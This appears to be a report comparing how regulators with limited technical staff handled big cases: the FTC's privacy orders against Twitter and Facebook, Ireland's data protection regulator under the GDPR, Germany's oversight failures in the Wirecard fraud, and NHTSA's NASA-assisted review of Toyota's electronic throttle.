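Twitter called his account false and inconsistent, and it had dismissed him, which gave him a possible motive to exaggerate. But the company had already paid $150 million in May 2022 to settle a separate charge that it had broken the order. Between 2013 and 2019, it had used phone numbers and email addresses people had given for security purposes to target advertising. Twitter disclosed this itself in 2019, after several rounds of outside assessments.

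### The FTC's defence

The FTC's leaders conceded that the early assessments had been weak. Vladeck, who had praised them in 2012, told MLex in 2019 that "we probably would write them differently", and Simons said the agency was reviewing its approach.

The FTC told Congress in 2020 that, despite its small staff, it had brought more privacy cases and won larger fines than any other privacy regulator in the world. It also said the law limited what it could do, and asked for broader powers to fine companies and write privacy rules, which more staff would not have given it.

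The three commissioners who approved the Facebook settlement wrote that the penalty and new conditions far exceeded what the FTC could expect to win in court years later (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019, *In re Facebook, Inc*). Two commissioners voted against it. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that the violations resulted directly from Facebook's business of targeting advertising at its users (Chopra, 2019, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*). If he is right, better assessments may detect violations sooner, but the company will still have a reason to commit them.

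The FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023 to bring in more engineers and data specialists, but the agency as a whole has since been shrinking. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut the staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100, and the FTC's 2026 budget request was based on the lower number. Those 1,100 would include everyone who reviews mergers and pursues fraud. Meta's order runs until 2040, so a smaller agency will have to read Meta's assessments and follow up on the findings.

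## Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the largest platforms

Ireland's data protection regulator audited Facebook with its own staff before the FTC began relying on a firm that Facebook paid. Facebook's Irish subsidiary held the contract with every user outside the United States and Canada, so it had to follow Irish data protection law. The regulator, then called the Data Protection Commissioner, became the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in 2018. That year a new European rule also made it the lead privacy regulator for Google, Apple, Microsoft and many other technology companies.

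### The audit of Facebook Ireland

In 2011 the office had 22 staff and cost €1.52 million to run, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commissioner sees 48% surge in number of complaints*. The Facebook audit took up about a quarter of its staff for three months and required technical help from University College Dublin, according to the annual report of the commissioner, Billy Hawkes, quoted in *Record numbers of complaints, data breaches and more* (2012). So five or six people examined a company with some 800 million users. PwC later used a team more than twice as large.

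The team looked into complaints from an Austrian student campaign called Europe-versus-Facebook, the Norwegian Consumer Council and individual users. It also built on earlier work by Canadian, American, Nordic and German regulators. The Data Protection Commissioner's *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2011) praised the company's full cooperation and its "positive approach and commitment" to privacy.

The auditors noticed the weakness that later led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They did not accept that relying on app developers to follow Facebook's policies was enough to protect users' data, and they asked for clearer information and better controls for users. But the remedy was a list of "best practice" improvements that Facebook agreed either to make or to "consider positively". Developers could still collect data about users' friends for years afterwards.

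When Hawkes's office reviewed Facebook's progress in 2012, it was satisfied with the great majority of the company's steps and gave it four weeks to deal with the rest, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland's DPA satisfied with Facebook Ireland implementation of best practice* reported. Neither the audit nor the review included formal decisions on the complaints, according to TheJournal.ie (2012). The office could not fine Facebook at the time, but it could have issued a binding enforcement notice. It had already identified the problem with apps, so its choice of remedy probably mattered more than its lack of technical staff, though more staff might have helped it check what developers were doing.

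Hawkes warned that the office could not put the same effort into other multinationals without more resources. Ireland's development agency had been attracting such companies for years, and he thought people had underestimated what it would take to regulate them. The EU was already planning to give his office a larger role. Hawkes said at a 2012 conference that it could not fill that role with 22 staff, according to The Irish Times' *Extra data protection staff needed*.

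### The lead-regulator rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Under it, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one regulator, in the country of its "main establishment". The main establishment is usually where the company has its central administration or makes its key decisions about data.

A woman in Spain who believes Instagram has misused her data can complain to the Spanish regulator, which passes the case to the DPC because Instagram's owner, Meta, has its EU base in Dublin. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If one does, the DPC must either change its draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit. The board can outvote the DPC, and its decision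 is binding.

The rule spares companies from satisfying dozens of regulators with different views, but it concentrates the work in a few countries. *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner, 2021) lists Apple, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, TikTok, Twitter, Adobe, Oracle and Salesforce among the companies for which the DPC was the lead regulator. Luxembourg's regulator led on Amazon, the Netherlands' on Netflix and Uber, and Sweden's on Spotify. The paper slightly overstates the DPC's control when it says that no other regulator could intervene once the DPC asserted its lead role, because the GDPR lets other regulators take urgent measures in their own countries for up to three months.

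Ireland is a small country whose taxpayers fund the DPC, but two-thirds of the cross-border complaints the DPC leads on first went to a regulator in another country, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Irish government therefore has to pay to investigate companies that employ many people in Ireland, mostly for the benefit of people elsewhere. For general-purpose AI models, the EU later chose central supervision by the European Commission instead.

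### Staff, money and technical skill

The DPC has grown a great deal since Hawkes's warning. Its budget was about €17 million in 2020, €19 million in 2021, €28 million in 2024 and €29 million in 2025, roughly 19 times what the office cost in 2011. Its recent staffing figures also show how hard it was to keep people:

| Year | Joined | Left | Staff at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 45 | 45 | 196 |
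| 2023 | 44 | 24 | 213 |
| 2024 | 70 | 27 | 251 |
| 2025 | 66 | 22 | 295 |

In 2022 the DPC lost more than a fifth of its staff, as many people as it hired. Someone who leaves in the middle of a large investigation takes knowledge of the case with them, so the number of departures understates the disruption.

The best-known count of technical staff is in *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (Ryan, 2020). Johnny Ryan worked at the time for Brave, which had a commercial interest in stricter enforcement because it makes a web browser that blocks trackers. His team asked every national data protection authority in the EU and the UK, and Germany's regional ones, how many full-time-equivalent staff with a technical background worked on investigations or enforcement. The question excluded people who only maintained the authority's own computers, but the count included vacancies and technology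 specialists in policy and research, so it probably overstated how many people could examine a company's systems.

Ryan found 305 specialists. Germany had 101, Spain 36, France 28, the UK 22 and Ireland 21, while seven national authorities had two or fewer. Specialists made up 15% of the Irish DPC's staff, compared with 3% of the 680 employees at Britain's ICO. But the DPC led more cross-border cases than any other authority, including those against Google and Facebook.

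A year later, Ryan had moved to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, where he and Alan Toner repeated the survey. They counted 293 specialists, or 9.7% of the staff of EU authorities. The new count left out the UK and unfilled posts. Without the UK's 22 specialists, the 2020 total was 283, so the number had risen slightly.

The DPC has continued to recruit technical staff. In 2025 it advertised for "regulatory technologists" at two grades and began equipping a technology lab for research and investigations.

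### How many cases were undecided?

Ryan and Toner's most widely quoted finding was that 98% of major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. They subtracted the four draft decisions the DPC had sent to other regulators since May 2018 from the 164 cases it was leading in May 2021. The number of cases came from the European Data Protection Board, and they obtained the number of drafts through freedom of information requests.

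This shows how rarely the DPC reached a draft decision, but it is a rough measure of the regulator's work. The European database behind such figures can group several complaints together, and a case might end without a draft if the company settles the complaint. The DPC's own figures are much more favourable. By the end of 2025 it had concluded 1,519 (79%) of the 1,927 valid cross-border complaints for which it was the lead authority.

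The DPC's measure has the opposite weakness, because it counts a settled request for someone's data the same as an investigation of a whole platform. The DPC concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, of which 163 ended in an amicable settlement and only six in a decision. It still had 53 cross-border inquiries open. Its record is therefore much better on everyday complaints than on the large investigations that critics care about most.

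Ryan and Toner also compared Ireland with Spain, whose regulator had produced 41 draft decisions on a smaller budget, and argued that money was no longer the main problem. But their map of major technology companies shows none with its EU base in Spain, so the Spanish cases were probably simpler and the companies less willing to spend years in court. The comparison shows that a regulator of similar size could produce many more decisions, but not that it could do so against Google or Meta.

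Others thought the DPC preferred advice to enforcement. In July 2021 the Irish parliament's justice committee urged it to "move from emphasising guidance to emphasising enforcement". In 2025 the DPC still gave a lot of advice. It recorded 498 supervisory engagements with multinational technology companies that year and finished one large inquiry into a platform. Early advice can prevent violations that would take years to punish, though outsiders can't easily tell how often companies follow it.

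### When other regulators overruled Ireland

The DPC issued its first decision against a large platform, Twitter, in December 2020, and by the end of 2025 its fines totalled €4.04 billion. But other regulators forced it to impose some of the largest fines.

In the WhatsApp case, the DPC proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million for not telling users clearly enough how the company used their data. After other regulators objected, the European Data Protection Board made the DPC reconsider, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In 2023 the board ordered the DPC to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, although the DPC had thought an order to stop the transfers was enough. The fine was €1.2 billion, about 30% of the total the DPC has imposed since 2018.

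The regulators disagreed about the law as well as the size of fines. In its draft decisions on Facebook and Instagram, the DPC accepted that Meta could use people's data for personalised advertising because the advertising was part of its contract with them. The board rejected this view in December 2022. It also told the DPC to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handled especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

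The DPC sued the board over these new investigations, arguing that the board could not tell a national regulator what to investigate. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC. The judges held that other regulators may object to the scope of an investigation as well as its conclusions, and that the board may order the lead regulator to widen the investigation.

More investigators would not have settled these disputes, because the DPC had finished its work and drawn different conclusions from the evidence. ICCL's *5 years* (2023) likewise argues that lack of funding does not seem to be the main cause of the problem. However, resources can affect a regulator's judgement. Ryan wrote in 2020 that authorities hesitated to act against big companies because they could not afford to defend their decisions in court. A regulator with that worry might choose a smaller fine or a narrower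 investigation without giving cost as the reason.

The DPC and other regulators resolved some cases without the board. The other regulators accepted the DPC's 2025 decision against TikTok, and the DPC settled an objection to a draft on Microsoft by revising the draft.

### Years in court

A court must confirm every fine before the DPC can collect it, and companies can appeal. In 2025 the DPC imposed €530.8 million in fines and collected €125,000, all of it from a Dublin education authority that did not contest its fine.

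In November 2024, LinkedIn appealed a €310 million fine over targeted advertising. A year later the High Court was still considering preliminary questions, such as whether LinkedIn could introduce evidence it had not shown the DPC. Meta asked for a hearing on the same questions in two appeals of its own, and the court refused.

TikTok appealed against a €530 million fine and an order to stop sending Europeans' data to China unless it complied with the GDPR within six months. It told the High Court that compliance could cost billions of dollars and force it to relocate thousands of staff. In November 2025 the court suspended the order until the appeal, on condition that TikTok told users more about the transfers. The DPC appealed against the suspension, and in December the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

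Extra investigators would have done little to speed up these proceedings, but not all the delays came from litigation. In 2018 a user asked Meta for data that its download tools did not provide, and Meta refused. The DPC opened an inquiry and issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025. Meta challenged that draft in court two months later, after seven years had already passed.

### TikTok's inaccurate evidence

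The TikTok case also showed how much a large inquiry can depend on what the company says. TikTok told the DPC that it stored no European users' data in China and that staff there could only view data held on servers in other countries. The DPC based its investigation on this account.

In April 2025, after the DPC had sent its draft decision to other regulators, TikTok admitted that the account was wrong. It had discovered in February that some European data was on Chinese servers. The DPC expressed "deep concern", but its decision that month covered only remote access. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July into the storage of the data on those servers, and inspected TikTok's offices in November.

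It is not clear whether the DPC could have found the data itself. An inspector would have needed a reliable list of TikTok's servers and access to check what was on them, and TikTok itself apparently did not know what was on them. The ICO had a similar problem with Google's hard drive in 2010, but the DPC, unlike the ICO at that time, had technical staff. A regulator may need to test a company's most important factual claims before building a case on them.

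### New deadlines and the position in 2026

In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on how national authorities handle cross-border GDPR cases, which applies from April 2027. A lead regulator will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. It must also send the other authorities concerned an early summary of the main issues, which could lead them to raise disagreements about an investigation's scope while it is still easy to widen. The deadlines do not apply to national courts, so they will not shorten appeals like TikTok's.

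Meeting them will be harder if the DPC's other work continues to grow. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, while its staff grew by about 18%. Many people had used AI to write their complaints, which made the paperwork longer and more complicated.

The DPC now has three commissioners instead of one, as Ryan and Toner had recommended. In 2026 it fined MTCH, the company behind Tinder, €11 million over its handling of users' requests for their data. At the start of that year, the DPC also had a pending inquiry into whether X lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok AI models. It had opened the inquiry in April 2025 and was still gathering information eight months later.

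## German financial regulators and Wirecard

On 22 June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in the Philippines probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later. Wirecard had given its regulators no earlier warning, unlike TikTok, which corrected its false account of where it stored data before the Irish regulator issued its decision.

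Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. Its reported revenue grew from €272 million in 2010 to €2 billion in 2018, the year the company joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. Wirecard said partner firms handled payments where it had no licence, mostly outside Europe, and it counted the fees as its own revenue. In April 2019 the Financial Times (FT) reported that three of these partners had produced almost all of Wirecard's profit in 2016. Trustees supposedly held the missing €1.9 billion as security for this partner business.

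The Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, so the European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to review how the German authorities had responded. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found serious weaknesses but did not list a lack of staff among them.

### Two stages of supervision

From 2005, a private association, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), carried out the first check of listed companies' accounts. Companies took part voluntarily. FREP chose accounts by rotation, at random or because of a warning sign, questioned the company, and asked it to accept any errors it found. BaFin, the public financial regulator, could open its own examination if the company refused to cooperate or rejected the findings, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work. BaFin could also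 ask FREP to examine a company, but could not give it instructions or set it deadlines.

This was a form of delegation, which regulators also use in aircraft certification, and it was suited to finding honest mistakes. In 15 years and 1,537 examinations, companies refused to cooperate only 33 times. FREP believed companies spoke more openly to experienced accountants than to an authority that could punish them. But FREP could question only the company and the people the company named, so it could not ask a bank whether an account existed.

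FREP had already examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts, taking more than 19 months instead of the usual eight, and found no errors. ESMA criticised FREP for leaving out some of the largest items in the accounts and for not speaking to a whistleblower who had offered to talk. FREP had also accepted a one-page, unsigned report from an investigator hired by Wirecard. FREP replied that ESMA was judging with hindsight. It noted that, according to a key witness for the prosecutors, Wirecard's managers did not decide to commit the fraud until late 2015. If so, the 2014 accounts may have contained little evidence of fraud, although more detailed questions about Wirecard's partners could have helped FREP later.

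### The examination of 2019

On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspicions of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore subsidiary. BaFin asked FREP on 15 February to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. FREP first had to ask whether Wirecard would take part. It sent its first questions on 1 April, and the last answers arrived in June.

By then the FT had published its more serious findings about the partner firms. FREP knew of these articles but did not widen its examination until 30 October, after the FT had published internal Wirecard documents. BaFin's accounting and market-abuse teams told ESMA that they had not known about the spring articles, although BaFin had access to the FT.

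Wirecard had meanwhile hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and FREP decided to wait for the result. FREP did not see the letter setting out KPMG's task until January 2020. KPMG reported in April that it could not adequately trace payments of about €1 billion into the trustees' accounts, and that it had received no bank statements for them. FREP then took almost a month to send its next questions. When it concluded in July 2020, after 17 months, that Wirecard's accounts were wrong, the company was already insolvent.

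Press reports blamed a lack of staff. DW's *Wirecard overseen by 'only one' German regulatory staffer* (2020) repeated a newspaper report that one employee had handled the case, and CoinDesk's *German Regulator Had Just 1 Person Checking Wirecard's $3.1B Books* (2020) cited Reuters for a similar claim. A FREP team normally had five members, of whom two did most of the work and three voted on the result. But BaFin told ESMA that "essentially one FREP examiner" was responsible for the Wirecard procedure, and that FREP probably lacked the capacity to do otherwise. The press figure therefore seems roughly right for the daily work. FREP's examiners also typically worked on several other companies at once.

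| Body | Task | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREP | Accounts of 548 listed companies | about 15 | €6.2 million a year |
| BaFin's accounting team | Second-stage examinations | 10, of whom six reviewed accounts | €2.5 million a year, shared with another team |
| KPMG | Wirecard alone | up to 40 | €10 million over six months |

ESMA nevertheless judged that both bodies had enough staff for their normal work and had assigned enough to Wirecard, though neither could expand quickly in an emergency. FREP had €400,000 a year for special investigations, while KPMG's work reportedly cost 25 times that. FREP's Wirecard team averaged 24 years of professional experience, but FREP said it employed nobody with the skills for a forensic audit, which involves tracing money and testing whether documents are genuine. Like the ICO's officials at Google, the examiners had expertise in a related field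 but not in the one needed.

### Why a bigger team might not have been enough

More examiners could have shortened the delays, and ESMA was inclined to think that extra checks might have exposed the fraud earlier. But KPMG's much larger team did not prove fraud either, because the partner firms would not fully cooperate and nobody provided the bank statements.

The FT's reporters had made progress by asking people outside Wirecard. Internal documents listed 34 clients whose payments had supposedly passed through Al Alam, a partner in Dubai. Fifteen of them told the FT that they had never heard of Al Alam, and another eight had stopped trading before the period in question. FREP believed its duty of confidentiality ruled out similar inquiries. Proof came in June 2020, when the banks told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that the confirmations of the €1.9 billion were forgeries.

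BaFin had stronger powers once a case reached the second stage. It could demand documents from the company, its staff and its auditors, and inspect offices without consent. But BaFin said it could not require banks to hand over account information in such a case. Public prosecutors had full powers to investigate fraud, but BaFin and FREP both believed they needed specific evidence before they could report a suspected crime. ESMA concluded that BaFin and FREP might lack the powers to gather that evidence.

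FREP and BaFin also disagreed about who should investigate fraud. FREP thought BaFin could take over if it suspected fraud by top managers, but BaFin thought the law left such cases with FREP. They had discussed fraud at a meeting in October 2015 and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed.

BaFin knew too little about FREP's work to judge properly whether to take over. It first asked for a written progress report in May 2020, more than a year into the examination, and decided that it had no substantial doubts. FREP had disputed whether it owed BaFin such reports, and a clear agreement between the two bodies would have cost far less than a forensic team.

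### A technology company that owned a bank

BaFin's powers over Wirecard also depended on what kind of company Wirecard was. In 2017, after a joint examination with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, BaFin classed the parent company as a technology company rather than a financial holding group. The European Central Bank later took the same view, according to the law firm CBH, which cites a parliamentary committee paper.

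As a result, the finance ministry confirmed to parliament, BaFin directly supervised only the subsidiary Wirecard Bank. BaFin dealt with the parent only as a listed company. The partner business ran through other subsidiaries in Dubai, Ireland and Germany, so the missing money belonged to a part of the group that BaFin did not directly supervise.

BaFin could in some circumstances commission a special audit of a company it supervised directly, or reject that company's choice of auditor. On the day Wirecard admitted that the money was probably missing, BaFin ordered daily reports on Wirecard Bank's cash and sent in a special representative to watch the bank's payments. With similar powers over the whole group, BaFin might have ordered a forensic audit before Wirecard commissioned its own, but only if it had distrusted the company enough to do so.

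The classification also left a gap in anti-money-laundering supervision. BaFin believed that the state of Bavaria, or the district government of Lower Bavaria, was responsible for supervising the parent company. According to a parliamentary question quoted in the Bundesregierung's *Zur Einstufung der Wirecard AG als Technologieunternehmen* (2020), the district first had contact with BaFin on 25 February 2020. In late May, the two were still discussing who was responsible. On 25 June, the day Wirecard filed for insolvency, Bavaria's interior ministry told BaFin that the question remained open and that the state did not consider the district responsible.

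More staff at BaFin would not have closed these gaps. The finance ministry argued that large payment companies should generally come under financial supervision, but said EU payments law did not allow Germany to require this on its own.

### The short-selling ban and the complaint against journalists

On 18 February 2019, three days after asking FREP to examine Wirecard, BaFin banned investors from opening or enlarging short positions in the company for two months. The ban protected Wirecard's share price from short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. In its announcement, *Wirecard AG* (2019), BaFin justified the ban by pointing to earlier attacks by short sellers and to a fall in the share price from €167 to €99 in just over two weeks.

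The Bundesbank had said that financial stability did not require a ban, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). But ESMA issued a positive opinion on the ban. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists, whom it suspected of manipulating the market through reports on Wirecard.

Investigating market manipulation was part of BaFin's job, and a fraudulent company can still be the target of illegal trading. But FREP misread both steps as signs that BaFin had reason to disbelieve the allegations. This was one of FREP's reasons for not pursuing the FT's articles in the spring of 2019. BaFin later called FREP's interpretation a misunderstanding.

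Confidentiality rules made such misunderstandings more likely. Early in 2019 an anonymous whistleblower sent BaFin a preliminary report by Wirecard's own lawyers in Singapore. BaFin believed it could not forward the report to FREP without the whistleblower's consent, so FREP received it only months later, from Wirecard.

### Deference, share trading and the auditor

Critics suspected that officials had treated Wirecard leniently because it was a national champion. BaFin answers to the finance ministry and sent it at least 17 reports on Wirecard between 2016 and 2020, some of them before BaFin acted. ESMA found a heightened risk of political influence but no evidence that the ministry had interfered. It could not rule out interference because it had no full record of telephone calls between BaFin and the ministry. The ministry maintained that BaFin had pursued allegations against Wirecard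 as well as against those who traded in its shares.

The evidence of deference to Wirecard's reputation is stronger. In its reply to ESMA, FREP defended its decisions by saying that the company was widely regarded as a "flagship" of German financial technology. The committee that scanned the press for FREP read German newspapers, which gave the FT's allegations less space. Wirecard's reputation could have affected the examiners' work without anyone ordering them to trust the company.

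ESMA's review was also limited, as it concentrated on the supervision of accounts and did not assess whether the short-selling ban, which ESMA had endorsed, was justified. Sven Giegold, a German Green politician, criticised this narrow scope (Giegold (2020), in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*).

BaFin's employees had been trading in Wirecard too, in growing volumes as the company neared collapse, according to Rappler (2021). In January 2021 BaFin reported one of them to prosecutors on suspicion of insider trading. The employee had sold investments linked to Wirecard's shares on 17 June 2020, a day before the company disclosed the problem with the €1.9 billion (BaFin (2021)). Managers had to approve staff trades, but BaFin kept no current record of what its employees owned. This serious weakness does not explain the slow examination, because FREP's examiners had declared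 that they held no Wirecard shares, and BaFin said nobody on its accounting team had traded them.

EY's failure matters more because checking that a client's money exists is a basic part of an audit, and EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years, including those for 2018. FREP had cited EY's approval of the 2015 accounts as a reason for dismissing earlier allegations. FREP never spoke to EY during the later examination. It asked Wirecard for permission in April 2019, received no formal consent, and did not ask again until May 2020. Germany's audit regulator could tell BaFin or FREP that an auditor had broken professional rules only if there was concrete evidence of errors in the accounts. BaFin therefore relied on FREP, which relied on EY and then on KPMG, and all of them depended heavily on documents from Wirecard.

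### The reform of 2021

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a committee of inquiry on 1 October 2020, and the committee published its final report on 22 June 2021 (Bundestag, 2021). In April 2021 a government witness told the committee that Germany's laws, rules and institutions had been unable to prevent the fraud (Bundestag, *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/42*, 2021). This explanation suited the government, whose finance ministry oversaw BaFin, because it blamed the system rather than anyone's decisions. But it fits what ESMA found about the two bodies' powers.

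BaFin's president announced his resignation in January 2021, and parliament passed a reform law later that year. The agreement that gave FREP its role ended on 31 December, and BaFin took over all supervision of company accounts. This removed both the dispute over which body should pursue fraud and the barriers to sharing information between them. BaFin had also banned its staff from trading in the shares of companies it supervised.

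ESMA's *Follow-up Report to the fast-track peer review* (2024) revisited the EU regulator's earlier recommendations. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), ESMA found that Germany had substantially strengthened the system and made BaFin more independent of both companies and the government. ESMA still wanted greater independence from the government and stricter rules on disclosing staff trades, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*.

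## US road-safety regulators and vehicle software

The panel that examined Wirecard's accounts had no forensic specialists and waited for a report from a firm the company had hired. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also lacked the specialists it needed when Toyota drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own, so in 2010 it borrowed a team from NASA. A decade later, NHTSA had to judge Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the company can change after selling the car.

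NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for dangerous faults in cars already on the road, and manufacturers must recall and remedy any vehicles that have them. Much of this work starts with drivers' complaints. Investigating software is harder because a fault may leave no physical trace, and a company can program a car to behave well during a test, as Volkswagen did to pass diesel emissions tests.

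### NASA's examination of Toyota's throttle

In older cars, a mechanical link connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls how much air enters the engine. From the 2002 model year, Toyota's Camry used sensors, a computer and a small motor instead. Some of the reported unintended accelerations had simple causes, such as floor mats that trapped the pedal or pedals that stuck. But more than half of the events that NASA reviewed involved large throttle openings of unknown cause, and NHTSA had few, if any, specialists in software or electronics to investigate them.

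NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) lists 33 engineers and scientists on the team, with skills ranging from software to human factors. They worked from March 2010 to January 2011, and NHTSA paid at least part of the cost.

The team began with the 426,911 complaints NHTSA had received about all makes of car since 2000. Expert reviewers classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas. Complaints had risen after publicity, but not consistently when Toyota's models switched to the electronic throttle.

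Toyota gave the team drawings, source code and meetings with its engineers. The team used automated tools to search more than 280,000 lines of code for anything that could open the throttle without the driver's input. They built models of the software and checked them on a test bench with a real pedal, computer and throttle. They also examined six cars bought from owners who had complained, and exposed the cars to stronger electromagnetic interference than certification requires. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

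NASA identified two ways in which the electronics might speed up a car without recording an error:

- Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a driver pressing the pedal, though both would need exactly the right resistance and timing. One pedal from a complainant's car did have a partial short circuit, caused by a "tin whisker", a thin crystal that can grow from tin plating. The team found no sign of the necessary faults in the six cars.
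- The main processor's software could malfunction in a way that the monitoring system missed. The team found nothing in the code that would start such a malfunction.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings. But it warned that no reasonable amount of testing could prove a modern car's software free of errors, so the absence of proof that the electronics were at fault "does not vindicate the system".

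Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, dropped this caution when he released the results in February 2011. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period," he said, according to IEEE Spectrum. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

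### The source code in court

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash in which a Camry suddenly accelerated, killing one woman and seriously injuring the driver, Jean Bookout. The jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and the dead woman's family, according to an Associated Press report reproduced in Bagnara (2021), *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability*.

Lawyers suing Toyota hired the engineer Michael Barr as their main software witness. Barr led seven engineers who studied the code in a secure room in Maryland, as he recounts in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). They spent about 18 months on it and could build on NASA's review.

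Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, contradict NASA on several points. Software can protect an important variable by storing a second copy and checking that the two match. NASA believed that Toyota protected its throttle variables this way, but Barr found that Toyota had not copied the one that set how far the throttle should open. Toyota had also told NASA that the software used at most 41% of a memory area called the stack, while Barr calculated 94%. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite other data.

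NASA also never received the source code for a second chip, supplied by Denso, that monitored the main processor. A Toyota witness testified that Toyota did not receive the code either. Barr's team obtained and reviewed it.

The Camry's software ran 24 tasks, and Barr argued that a single altered bit in memory could stop one of them, which he called Task X. Task X read the accelerator pedal and contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described. If Task X stopped, the throttle could stay open and the car would no longer respond to the pedal. In one vehicle test, the speed rose from 68 to more than 90 miles per hour, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

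The test shows what could happen if Task X stopped, but not that it stopped in Bookout's car. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence. He considered a software failure more likely than the alternatives, which can be enough in a civil trial. In another case that year, a federal judge admitted many expert opinions in part but excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" that could have been tested but was not, according to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013).

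NASA and Barr could both be right. NASA looked for proof that the electronics had caused the reported accelerations and found none, while Barr argued that the software was badly designed and probably to blame in one crash. Barr was working for one side, but if his account of what Toyota told NASA is correct, Toyota misled the borrowed NASA engineers much as TikTok misled the Irish regulator. The engineers had the skill to examine the code, but they did not have all of it and accepted some of Toyota's figures.

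### What borrowing did not solve

Borrowing experts from NASA solved NHTSA's immediate problem. Within ten months, NHTSA had an answer from people experienced in investigating spacecraft and aircraft accidents. It could hardly have recruited such people for a single case. NASA's involvement probably also made the result more credible.

But the NASA engineers' work for NHTSA ended with their report. By the time of the Oklahoma trial, nearly three years later, somebody needed to compare Barr's findings with NASA's and ask Toyota about the stack and the missing code. NHTSA was poorly placed to do this because it had relied on NASA to read the software. If it had employed its own specialists, they might also have warned LaHood that he was overstating the results.

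In 2012, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed NHTSA's oversight of vehicle electronics. According to Claims Journal (2012), the committee thought NHTSA needed to become more familiar with how manufacturers design safety into electronics and to learn to investigate faults that leave no physical trace. The committee's report, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, recommended a long-term strategy for overseeing electronics. A temporary team can't keep NHTSA familiar with the technology, because it changes after the team leaves.

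NHTSA also had to turn its findings into rules. After NASA's study, it considered requiring data recorders and brake override systems in all passenger vehicles and planned broad research on the reliability of electronic controls, according to the US Department of Transportation. Its rulemaking is generally slow. Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

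### Missed deadlines

NHTSA's ordinary investigations were slow too. The Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress in 2014 that the department's watchdog had issued three audits of NHTSA's defects office since 2002 (Scovel, *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*, 2014). Another audit in 2015 criticised the office's data analysis, staff size and training (Automotive Fleet, *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations*, 2015).

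The most detailed figures come from the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). A typical case starts with a preliminary evaluation and may proceed to a more thorough engineering analysis. A recall query examines whether a recall was adequate, and an audit query examines whether a company has met its legal duties. Anyone can also petition NHTSA to look into a defect. The inspectors compared two samples of investigations with NHTSA's targets:

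| Type of investigation | Target (days) | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 | 488 | – |
| Audit query | 120 | 1,053 | – |
| Defect petition | 120 | 339 | 175 |

In the older sample, 26 of 27 investigations missed their targets, as did seven of eight in the newer one. The shorter averages for 2021 don't prove that NHTSA had become faster, because half of those cases were still open when the inspectors counted and had had less time to run late.

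NHTSA's staff blamed limited resources and a surge in correspondence, among other things. Yet the investigating divisions and two supporting divisions grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, while the number of new investigations hardly changed. NHTSA opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and five engineering analyses a year from 2015 to 2017, compared with 17 and four a year from 2018 to 2021.

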